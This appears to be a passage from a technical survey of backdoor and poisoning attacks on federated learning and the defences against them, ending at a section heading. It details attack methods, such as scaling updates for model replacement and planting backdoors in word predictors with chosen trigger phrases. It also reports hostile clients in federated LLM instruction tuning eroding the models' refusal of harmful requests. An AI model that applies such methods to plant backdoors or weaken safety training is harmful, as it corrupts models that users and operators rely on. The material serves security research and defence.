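Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that under plain averaging one client can plant a backdoor in one round. The server in their set-up adds η/n times the sum of the updates to the global model G, where η is a learning rate. Near convergence the honest updates almost cancel out. A client that wants the next global model to be X therefore submits

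$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G)+G,$$

and the server's own scaling turns this into X. The attacker can prepare X by training G on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of striped walls as birds. In the second, a word predictor trained on posts from about 80,000 Reddit users, the attacker wanted the model to complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. The attacker does not have to alter inputs to trigger these semantic backdoors. In both tasks, a single malicious update scaled by 100 immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Poisoning only the training data had no effect in a single round.

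Model poisoning kept its advantage over data poisoning when attackers took part repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of clients was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. In word prediction, attackers controlling eight of 80,000 clients achieved a backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed far more clients, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in one place and 2.5%, or 2,000, in another.

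Bhagoji and colleagues object that replacement fails before the model has converged, when honest updates do not cancel out. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacement as less realistic than a backdoor that clients build up over many rounds.

Krum makes model replacement easier because it selects one submitted model instead of averaging them all, so the attacker does not need to scale its update. The attacker submits a backdoored model close to the current global model. Because the honest models are scattered, the backdoored model is nearer to them than they are to each other. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, Krum was very likely to select such a model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

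Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median can block model replacement, but argue that Byzantine-robust rules have to assume a convex loss and identically distributed data. Their evidence is that a word predictor trained with a median reached only 16.2% accuracy without any attack, compared with 19.3% under averaging. Their argument is too strong as a statement about the proofs, because several convergence theorems cover non-convex losses and heterogeneous clients.

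The word predictor's design suggests an explanation unrelated to convexity. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of its parameters, and clients change only the embeddings of words in their own posts. If fewer than half the clients in a round use a word, most clients send a change of zero for its embedding, so the median is zero and the model learns nothing about that word in that round. The same would happen in the spam filter, which is convex.

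In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and later rose again without further hostile updates. They attribute this to a non-convex loss landscape. In their account, honest training first moves the model away from the backdoored one, whose close neighbours mostly lack the backdoor, and then tends to converge to another model that has it. They did not map the landscape to confirm this.

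### Limits on the length of updates

Model replacement requires a long update, so a server can try to stop it by limiting length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested norm clipping, which replaces an update u with

$$u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{\|u\|}\right),$$

so that no update is longer than M. They trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of certain writers as 1s. Unlike in most earlier tests, honest clients could have correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

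In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm to M = 3 hardly affected accuracy on the main task and largely stopped the attack, even when every round included a hostile client that knew the limit and trained within it. With this limit and 30 equally weighted clients, the attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but it helped to add random noise to the parameters, at a level much lower than differential privacy normally requires.

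The attack's success also depended on how often hostile clients took part, and it weakened when they made up less than 1% of the population. The attack was also harder when it targeted the 7s of more writers. Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping may be a valid defence against the backdoor attacks known at the time, but left open whether an attacker could make better use of an update limited in size.

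A good clipping limit was harder to find on other tasks. In word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping left three backdoors in a Reddit word predictor with accuracies of 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding weak noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%.

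The right limit also depends on how long honest updates are. *FTA* (2023), which proposes a backdoor attack with flexible triggers, tested a limit equal to the average length of the updates, excluding the longest and shortest. This limit undermined earlier attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet but not on FEMNIST, where each client is a different writer. In round 10, honest updates had a length of 1.2 on FEMNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Differences between writers may partly explain this gap. If so, heterogeneity weakens clipping by forcing the server to accept longer updates.

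The length an attacker needs depends on the backdoor as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured it for variations on one sentence:

| Trigger | Word the model should suggest | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| pasta from Astoria is | palatable | 89.5 |
| pasta from Astoria is | delicious | 53.3 |
| pasta from Astoria is | amazing | 37.3 |
| pasta from Astoria tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

"Tastes" is much rarer than "is" in the Reddit posts, and "amazing" is much more common than "delicious". Rare triggers and common answers therefore produce updates with smaller norms.

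### Edge-case backdoors

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues with edge-case backdoors, which target natural inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in training or test data. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are absent from the dataset, labelled as trucks. For digits, they used 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s. Because honest clients have few or no such examples, their training does not correct the error, and many small malicious updates can add up.

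The weakest attacker, which Wang and colleagues call black-box, trains normally on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. A white-box attacker also controls the training procedure. Whenever its model drifts more than δ from the global model, the attacker moves it back within that distance, so the final update passes a length limit. The attacker can then scale the update, as in model replacement, provided the result stays within the limit.

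In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and on tweets labelled as positive or negative, the server sampled ten clients per round and the attacker took part once every ten rounds. After careful tuning, the white-box attack got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, an approximate geometric median and weak noise. The black-box attack worked against clipping and the geometric median. Krum stopped it on both tasks and Multi-Krum only on CIFAR-10, probably because the attack's unconstrained training produced updates that were too long. These tests started from models that had already been trained to some extent, which favours the attacker. The CIFAR-10 model, for example, began with an accuracy of 77.7%.

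Wang and colleagues weakened the backdoor by giving honest clients correctly labelled edge-case examples, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples. This explains much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients had examples of the targeted digits.

Where Krum stopped the black-box attack, it also rejected updates from some honest clients. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. In another, ordinary images were spread evenly over 90 clients, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes. Krum kept out the backdoor but also rejected this client, and the model classified that airline's planes badly. With plain averaging, the model learned from the client but also acquired the backdoor.

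### What the theory of edge cases establishes

Wang and colleagues also prove that backdoors exist whenever a network has adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small alteration causes it to misclassify. Suppose altering each edge-case input by at most ε would produce the attacker's label. The attacker looks for a change to the weights W of one layer that has the same effect without altering the input. The new weights must give the old outputs on all ordinary examples and the altered outputs on the edge cases. These requirements are linear equations in the change ΔW. If the layer's activations on all the examples are linearly independent, a solution exists with

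$$\|\Delta W\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho},$$

where m is the number of edge cases and ρ is the smallest singular value of the table of activations, a measure of how independent they are. (The proof also assumes that no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1.) For ε = 0.5, m = 100 and ρ = 10, a change of norm 0.5 is enough. A matching lower bound grows as the edge cases come closer to ordinary examples, which favours unusual inputs.

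The independence condition is demanding because the layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists near the trained one, not that hostile clients can move the global model there through a given aggregation rule.

Its argument relies on spare capacity, meaning parameters that the ordinary examples leave undetermined, and doesn't require non-convexity. A linear classifier with more inputs than training examples satisfies the same kind of equations, and its loss is convex. The experiments are consistent with this. The backdoor was easier to plant in a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network and harder to plant in a thinner one. For tweets, the attack worked easily when the network's internal vectors had at least 100 entries and became harder below that. Smaller networks were also less accurate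 on the main task.

Two further propositions concern detection. The first shows that deciding whether a network agrees with a given labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in the worst case. A server may still detect the backdoors that attackers actually plant. The second proposition constructs two networks that differ only in a region so small that a gradient-based search is unlikely to find it. The published proof sketch assumes uniform inputs and defines this region as those whose average is at least ½, but that is half of all inputs. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the argument, because the region then contains at most a fraction $e^{-d_x/8}$ of inputs with $d_x$ entries, which is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

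### How long a backdoor lasts

Once hostile clients stop taking part, honest training may overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor for 10,000 rounds and found that backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, because honest updates are large and similar at that stage. Backdoors inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Those with a common trigger phrase or a rare answer faded faster, but even a poor one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single hostile update.

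*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by placing them in parameters that change little during training. Across ten language and image tasks, these backdoors lasted twice as long as those from the best earlier attacks.

A quadratic loss illustrates why this helps. If the loss has curvature c along a parameter and the server takes steps of size 0.1, each round multiplies the attacker's displacement by 1 − 0.1c. After 50 rounds, only 0.5% of the displacement remains with c = 1, but 95% remains with c = 0.01. The loss is strongly convex in both directions, so honest training would eventually remove both displacements. A backdoor can therefore persist long after the attacker leaves, even without a loss barrier between separate minima, provided the loss is nearly flat along the parameters the attacker changed.

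### Backdoors in a few layers

An attacker can also look for the parameters on which the backdoor depends most. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) concentrates the poison in a few layers of the network. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a hostile client can find them:

1. The client trains one copy of the global model on clean data and another on data with the trigger.
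2. It replaces one layer of the malicious copy with the same layer of the clean copy and measures how far the backdoor's success rate falls. It does this for each layer in turn and ranks the layers by the fall.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, it moves malicious layers into the clean copy until the backdoor works about as well as in the fully malicious one.

The client can then poison only the layers it needs to and leave the rest as honest training produced them. As with the hybrid attack of Özfatura and colleagues on sensitive parameters, this hardly changes the distances Krum measures between whole updates, but the median still limits how far each parameter can shift.

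This search is meant to help the attacker avoid detection, whereas *Neurotoxin* is meant to keep later training from erasing the backdoor. These goals can conflict because a layer that is critical for the backdoor may also be one that honest clients change a lot.

### Language models

Text gives an attacker many rare inputs to choose from. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) plants the backdoor in the embeddings of rare words, much like the weight of "xylorin" in the spam filter. The hostile update is short because it changes few parameters. Under the tightest length limit that did not reduce accuracy on clean text, the backdoor developed a little more slowly but became nearly as effective. When enough noise was added to interfere noticeably with the main task, the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time.

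A coordinate-wise median should block this attack in any round where most clients do not use the rare word, but it should also impair honest learning as much as it does in the Reddit word predictor.

The problem is broader in federated instruction tuning, where clients fine-tune a large pretrained language model on examples of instructions and good answers. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Ye and colleagues had hostile clients train on automatically generated examples that undermine the model's refusal of harmful requests. The attack reduced the rate of safe answers by as much as 70%, and the existing federated defences they tested restored at most four percentage points.

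The hostile clients in this attack train normally and poison only their data. The same method failed against Bhagoji and colleagues' image classifier when one client in ten was hostile. It may have worked here because a pretrained model already contains the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests, so fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing. The updates also come from ordinary training on fluent text, so a rule that looks for abnormal vectors has little to detect.

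## Tests under conditions closer to deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far controlled between 5% and 25% of the clients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be about 250 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021), which had two Google employees among its four authors, uses this example to argue that researchers have greatly overstated the danger of untargeted attacks.

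### Which attackers are plausible

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they alter updates or only data, whether they can see the current global model, and whether they act once before training or adapt in every round. They consider only two of the eight combinations realistic: model poisoning that is renewed every round by an attacker who can see the model, and data poisoning carried out once by an attacker who cannot. An attacker who can alter updates has broken into the device and can read the model there, so model poisoning without access to the model does not occur. An attacker with that access has no reason to settle for poisoned data or a single intervention, while one without it has nothing to adapt to from round to round.

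Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could plausibly control up to 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. These figures are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements. Model poisoning requires an attacker to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or to take over other people's phones and evade malware detection. The attacker must then keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank or advertising fraud.

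However, the share of devices an attacker can buy with a given budget depends on the size of the federation. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million. In a federation of 10,000 phones, $2,500 buys about 1%.

### How often hostile clients take part

If 0.1% of a large client population is hostile and the server samples 100 clients per round, the probability that a round has no hostile client is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. At least one hostile client is therefore present in 9.5% of rounds, but a hostile majority would require 51 or more. The table gives the same calculation for other hostile shares.

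| Hostile share of population | Rounds with at least one hostile client | Probability of a hostile majority in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 10⁻¹⁷⁵ |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10⁻¹²⁴ |
| 1% | 63% | 10⁻⁷³ |
| 10% | 99.997% | 10⁻²⁴ |

A lone hostile client has little effect on a robust rule. If the other 99 values for a parameter are normally distributed, one extreme value moves the median by about 0.013 standard deviations. When 0.1% of clients are hostile, the average shift is roughly 0.001 standard deviations per round, compared with about 0.32 when 20 of every 100 are hostile. The server can also set its rule to tolerate only five hostile clients, since six or more appear in about one round in a billion. This reduces the permanent error in the convergence bounds, because that error grows with the share of hostile clients the rule tolerates.

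Sampling does not protect a plain average in the same way, because a single hostile client can ruin the model. If 0.1% of clients are hostile, the first one appears in the sample after about ten rounds.

The table also assumes that hostile clients are available as often as honest ones. Real phones may be switched off, busy or offline, but an attacker's simulated phone can always be ready. If only 5% of honest phones but all hostile ones are available at any moment, a hostile share of 0.1% in the population becomes about 2% among the clients the server samples from.

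### Tests with up to 34,000 clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues trained neural networks on three datasets, each split unevenly among clients. They divided FEMNIST's handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, Purchase's shopping records among 5,000 and CIFAR-10's photographs among 1,000. The server sampled 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two.

They also designed stronger attacks for these tests. In projected gradient ascent, a hostile client trains the global model to increase its loss on ordinary data, then scales the resulting update to the length that does the most damage under the server's rule. In data poisoning, the attacker mislabels examples and adjusts how many it uses. Using more examples produces a longer update, which does more harm under averaging or the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum rejects most such updates if a hostile client uses even slightly more data than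 an average client, but accepts most of them when the client uses about ten examples.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, at the shares of hostile clients they consider plausible, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% hostile clients, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. They also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile clients. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

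Limiting the length of each update works well here because it caps the attacker's total contribution. If no update can be longer than M and 0.1% of sampled clients are hostile, their updates can directly move the averaged model by at most 0.001M per round on average, or 0.5M over 500 rounds. With 10% hostile clients, the 500-round limit is 50M. This bound holds for any number of parameters and any loss, although a non-convex loss could still amplify a small displacement near a saddle point or a hump.

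The networks in these tests have non-convex losses, like the networks that failed in earlier experiments, yet they trained well under robust rules when few clients were hostile. A non-convex loss is therefore not enough to make these rules fail. The attacker must also bias the aggregate by a large enough amount in enough training rounds.

Norm bounding, the rule that takes the least computation, did about as well as the others. With 10% hostile clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10. Norm bounding computes only the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million distances if 5,000 clients take part in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that operators of large systems may not need the more complicated rules.

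### The claim about plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call even plain averaging highly robust in large federations. Their introduction gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

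These figures do not support the claim well. To explain why untargeted attacks matter, the same paper says that a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service. Model poisoning reduced accuracy by more than that on two of the three datasets. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, since its results section puts the loss at about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning.

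A larger problem is that they score an attack by the highest accuracy the global model reaches in any round. In their attack on plain averaging, a hostile client multiplies its update by a number such as 10²⁰, and they acknowledge that one such update prevents any further learning. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the population is three clients. With 50 clients sampled per round, one of the three appears every 227 rounds on average, and at least one appears in about 89% of runs of 500 rounds. Most runs should therefore end with a ruined model, while the reported accuracy comes from an earlier one. An operator could notice the collapse and restore the earlier model, but then monitoring would provide the protection rather than averaging.

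On the other two datasets, 0.01% of clients is half a client for Purchase and a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain how the simulations represented a fraction of a client.

### What the usual tests leave out

Some robust rules perform badly on uneven data even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack, per cent |
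|---|---|
| Plain average, norm bounding, trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| Geometric median | 84.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

Krum lost 40 points of accuracy, more than many attacks remove, although the other rules trained the same network successfully. It keeps only one client's update in each round, and each client here has only about 50 images. Multi-Krum uses the same distances but averages the updates it selects, which recovers almost all the accuracy. This suggests that noise and heterogeneity caused the loss, though the result does not separate their effects.

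Tests of defences often miss such weaknesses. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences. Around 30% used only MNIST, on which models resist attacks unusually well, and 40% used simple attacks such as flipping labels. Khan and colleagues also criticise how researchers distribute the data, choose the type of federation and training algorithm, and measure success. Training that converges slowly, for example, gives an attacker more rounds to act.

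*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10.

These choices make defences look stronger than they are, while testing with a high share of hostile clients makes attacks look stronger than they would be in a large system. Correcting one bias does not correct the other. Khan and colleagues normally kept the hostile share at 20% in their own tests so that others could compare the results with earlier work.

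*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that mistakes in the official code of several attacks inflated their published success. It also finds that experimental settings differ so much between papers that their results are hard to compare.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under conditions less favourable to the attacker. Between one and ten of the 100 clients were hostile, and the server sampled ten clients at random each round. Clients had uneven data and devices of different speeds, and some disconnected before sending an update. Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training instead of measuring it only in the final round.

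Some attacks became much weaker or less reliable. On a dataset of Texas hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, but model replacement, Neurotoxin and an attack that splits its trigger among clients did not. On the Purchase dataset, the split-trigger attack succeeded at one of the tested shares of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at that share. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The server used plain averaging throughout, so these results show how realistic participation affects attacks, but not how well robust aggregation rules work.

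Chen and colleagues also calculate that if the server samples a tenth of clients each round, a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected five rounds in a row. This understates the threat from a group. If ten of the 100 clients are hostile, the chance that at least one is selected in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) study a harder case, in which the server does not know how many clients are hostile or which attacks they use. One hostile group might plant a backdoor while another lowers overall accuracy. None of the existing defences the researchers tested was reliable in every case. But they gave the attackers access to all clients' data, an assumption that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider impractical.

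Yue and colleagues also propose an attack, Trapsetter, that searches for a model with parameters close to the normal model's but poor accuracy. They report 5–15% more impact than earlier attacks. Such a model can exist when the loss is non-convex, but also when it is convex and steep enough to rise sharply over a short distance.

### Whether an attacker needs arbitrary updates

Data poisoning is easier to carry out than model poisoning because the attacker does not have to break into the training software. How much weaker data poisoning is depends on which updates a dataset can produce. For the loss ½(w − x)², where x is a data point, the gradient is w − x, so a client can produce any gradient by choosing x. In logistic regression on images, each entry of the gradient is a prediction error multiplied by a pixel value. If pixels range from 0 to 1, no dataset can give that entry a magnitude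 greater than 1.

A client with more data trains for more local steps, so it can still send a long update. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping the amount of data each client may use. When hostile clients made up at most 0.1% of the population and used at most 100 times as much data as an average client, data poisoning had a negligible effect under every robust rule they tested.

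Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, ask whether protection against arbitrary updates is excessive if attackers can only change data. They prove that, in the worst case, data poisoning alone forces an excess loss of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

where G² is the bound on heterogeneity. They then prove that the trimmed mean with momentum limits the excess loss to the same order even when hostile clients send arbitrary updates. A weaker attacker therefore does not allow a fundamentally better guarantee.

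The earlier example with ten clients shows why. The two hostile clients sent x − 1, which is exactly the gradient that any client whose data consist of the number 1 sends. The uncertainty comes from not knowing whose data to trust, so it remains even if every client computes its gradient correctly.

The guarantee against arbitrary updates requires a smooth loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out networks whose loss has poor local minima. The lower bound uses a strongly convex quadratic loss. The proofs therefore do not show that the two kinds of attack are equally harmful to neural networks in general.

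These results also compare worst cases, so they are consistent with experiments in which data poisoning did much less damage, such as those of Fang and colleagues. In the proof's worst case, an attacker can place data points anywhere, whereas an attacker who must use valid images and labels has fewer options.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider honest clients whose data includes some corrupted examples. If b of each client's m examples are corrupt, the excess loss grows by an amount of order (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within a client. If G² is 10 and σ² is 1, then, ignoring constants, corrupting all the data of 10% of clients adds ten times as much excess loss as corrupting 10% of every client's data. Heterogeneity thus makes a few hostile clients more dangerous than the same amount of bad data spread evenly.

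### Fake clients, small federations and backdoors

The low shares of malicious clients in *Back to the Drawing Board* are realistic only if the operator keeps fake clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, but argue that an operator who admits millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it makes the system's safety depend on those checks.

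PoisonedFL and XFED make this assumption more important, because they work with fake clients or infected devices and do not need honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider access to those updates impractical, because a hostile client that waits for the slowest honest one may miss the deadline. In the successes described earlier, however, both attacks still controlled about 5% or more of the clients. An attacker would have to register or infect that many, which is much easier in a federation of thousands than in one of a billion.

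In a federation of a few organisations, even one hostile member is far more than 0.01% of the participants. If five hospitals train a model together and one is hostile, the hostile share is 20%, about the same as in most of the laboratory attacks. All five usually take part in every round, so client sampling gives no protection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues do not test model poisoning in this setting, so they do not measure how much damage it would do. They argue that it is unlikely because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and face legal consequences, and because an outside attacker would have to remain inside an organisation's systems for a long time.

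In a test with 50 organisations, each of which collected data from many users, data poisoning had almost no effect even under plain averaging, whether the hostile users belonged to a few organisations or were spread among all of them. But one wholly poisoned organisation among 50 is only 2% of the federation, so the result does not extend to a federation of five with one poisoned.

The case for low risk is also weaker for backdoors, which *Back to the Drawing Board* does not test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word predictor trained with plain averaging, using eight of 80,000 clients. Those eight were 0.01% of the population, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning.

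### Evidence from deployed systems

Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three offer Krum or Bulyan, and the other 11 have no listed protection against poisoning. Four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Standard versions of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean cannot run under secure aggregation because they require access to those updates.

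Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on a deployed system. Both run simulations on public datasets, partly because companies do not release data from real federated training. An absence of known incidents would be weak evidence of safety because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may not know that it would have reached 85% without an attack.

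## Defences built in answer to the attacks, and how they were tested

ALIE and inner product manipulation hide hostile updates within the variance of honest ones, so several later defences reduce that variance before the server aggregates the updates. Other defences let the server compare updates with those from earlier rounds, or with an update it computes from its own data. A few offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet.

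### Client momentum

Client momentum is the running average m ← βm + (1 − β)g, in which the gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise in each gradient is independent with variance σ², the variance of the noise in m approaches

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

For β = 0.9 the variance is 5% of σ², so the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value, and for β = 0.99 it falls to 7%. Averaging does not shrink a bias that a hostile client adds in every round, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to reduce the bias by the same factor as the noise.

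In the earlier example of ½x², 12 hostile clients among 25 displaced the model trained with the median by 1.67. If honest clients send momentum and the server takes small steps, the displacement falls to 0.38 with β = 0.9 and 0.12 with β = 0.99.

Momentum gives training a memory of past gradients, which permutation-invariant algorithms lack. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable aggregation rule and identically distributed data, training with momentum converges to a stationary point of a smooth non-convex loss. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extends the result to many existing rules and any minority of hostile clients. Its proof relies on honest clients' momentums drawing closer together as training proceeds. In its tests on three image datasets, combining momentum with a robust rule worked best, and either one alone performed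 poorly against some attacks.

Özfatura and colleagues measured the effect on a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 by 25 clients, five of which used the ALIE attack. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. All clients' data came from the same distribution, except in the last column.

| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.99, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
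| Trimmed mean | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Geometric median | 31.9 | 32.3 | 72.3 | 37.2 |
| Centred clipping | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 60.8 |

With one hostile client and no momentum, all three rules reached about 87%. The network is the same in every column, so a non-convex loss alone cannot explain why the trimmed mean gave 50% in one case and 83% in another. Noise is a more likely cause, although momentum also changes the path training takes. Uneven data cancelled much of the gain, because averaging over rounds removes only noise.

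Momentum also makes honest clients react slowly when the true gradient changes, because the gradients in m are on average 9 rounds old for β = 0.9 and 99 rounds old for β = 0.99.

Momentum can also make an attack more consistent. ALIE's shift follows the standard deviations of the honest updates, which change slowly. Özfatura and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its shifts in successive rounds, where 1 means the same direction, and found 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with momentum at β = 0.99. When they reversed the shift in every second round, training under the trimmed mean converged normally. ALIE therefore depends on its shifts adding up over many rounds, and momentum limits the size of each shift but doesn't disturb its direction.

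### Variance reduction

*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) removes noise by having clients send changes in the gradient. In most rounds of its algorithm, Byz-VR-MARINA, an honest client computes the gradient of one batch at both the previous and the current model and sends the difference. The server adds each difference to its previous aggregate and applies a robust rule to the results. In the other rounds, which occur with a small probability p, every client must compute the gradient on all its data.

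The difference contains little noise because both gradients come from the same examples. Suppose example j has the loss ½a_j(w − x_j)², with curvature a_j between 0.5 and 1.5. The gradients a_j(w − x_j) can differ between examples by whole units if the x_j do. But if the model moves by 0.01, each gradient changes by 0.01a_j, which is between 0.005 and 0.015. The noise in the difference therefore shrinks as the server's steps get shorter.

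Clients can also compress the differences, for instance by sending a random tenth of their entries. The server can detect a hostile client that sends more entries than the compression allows.

For smooth non-convex losses, the expected squared gradient settles at or below

$$\frac{24\,c\,G^2}{p}\cdot\frac fn,$$

where c describes the quality of the aggregation rule and G² is the bound on heterogeneity. If G = 0, the error disappears in the long run, even though each client computes most of its gradients on small batches. With uneven data it can be large. For c = 1, a hostile share of 20% and p = 0.05, the bound is 96G², which allows a gradient norm of 9.8G.

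The main experiment tested Byz-VR-MARINA on logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which made the loss strongly convex. Four honest clients and one hostile client all had access to the whole dataset. Byz-VR-MARINA reduced the excess loss by a roughly constant factor per round, both under four attacks and without an attack. The baselines did not achieve this rate. This result confirms the theory where its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about neural networks or uneven data.

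Karimireddy and colleagues obtain a similar benefit by adding a correction to client momentum. Halving the leading term of their bound on the average squared gradient takes four times as many rounds with ordinary momentum and about 2.8 times as many with the corrected version.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Momentum and variance reduction leave the differences between clients' data intact. Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in their 2020 paper on heterogeneous data, reduces these differences. The server randomly divides the clients' updates into small buckets, averages each bucket and passes the averages to a robust rule.

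Suppose 12 honest clients report values for one parameter, nine reporting 0 and three reporting 8. The mean is 2 but the median is 0, so the minority's values have no effect on the median. Now suppose the server pairs the clients at random, averages each pair, and takes the median of those averages. The three clients that reported 8 land in different pairs 73% of the time. Three averages are then 4 and three are 0, which makes the median 2. In the remaining cases, two of the three share a pair and the median is still 0.

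A hostile client contaminates the average of its whole bucket. With 20 hostile clients among 100, buckets of two leave 50 averages, of which up to 20 contain a hostile update, so the hostile share can rise from 20% to 40%. Buckets of three would leave about 33 averages, most of which could be contaminated. Bucketing therefore works only if the hostile share of clients is well below what the aggregation rule applied to the averages can tolerate.

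Allouah and colleagues object that the random division weakens the worst-case guarantee, and report that bucketing failed against strong attacks in their tests. They propose nearest neighbour mixing instead. If the server in the example allows for two hostile clients, it averages each value with its nine nearest neighbours, so each 0 becomes 0.8, each 8 becomes 2.4, and the median is 0.8. Bucketing gets closer to the mean when the random pairing is favourable, but nearest neighbour mixing does not depend on chance.

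Mixing greatly improved Krum in the earlier tests on unevenly distributed digits, but it cannot remove the ambiguity between an honest minority and an attacker. The lower bound of order (f/n)G² on the squared gradient still applies. Allouah and colleagues use mixing to reach that order with rules that otherwise would not.

### Centred clipping

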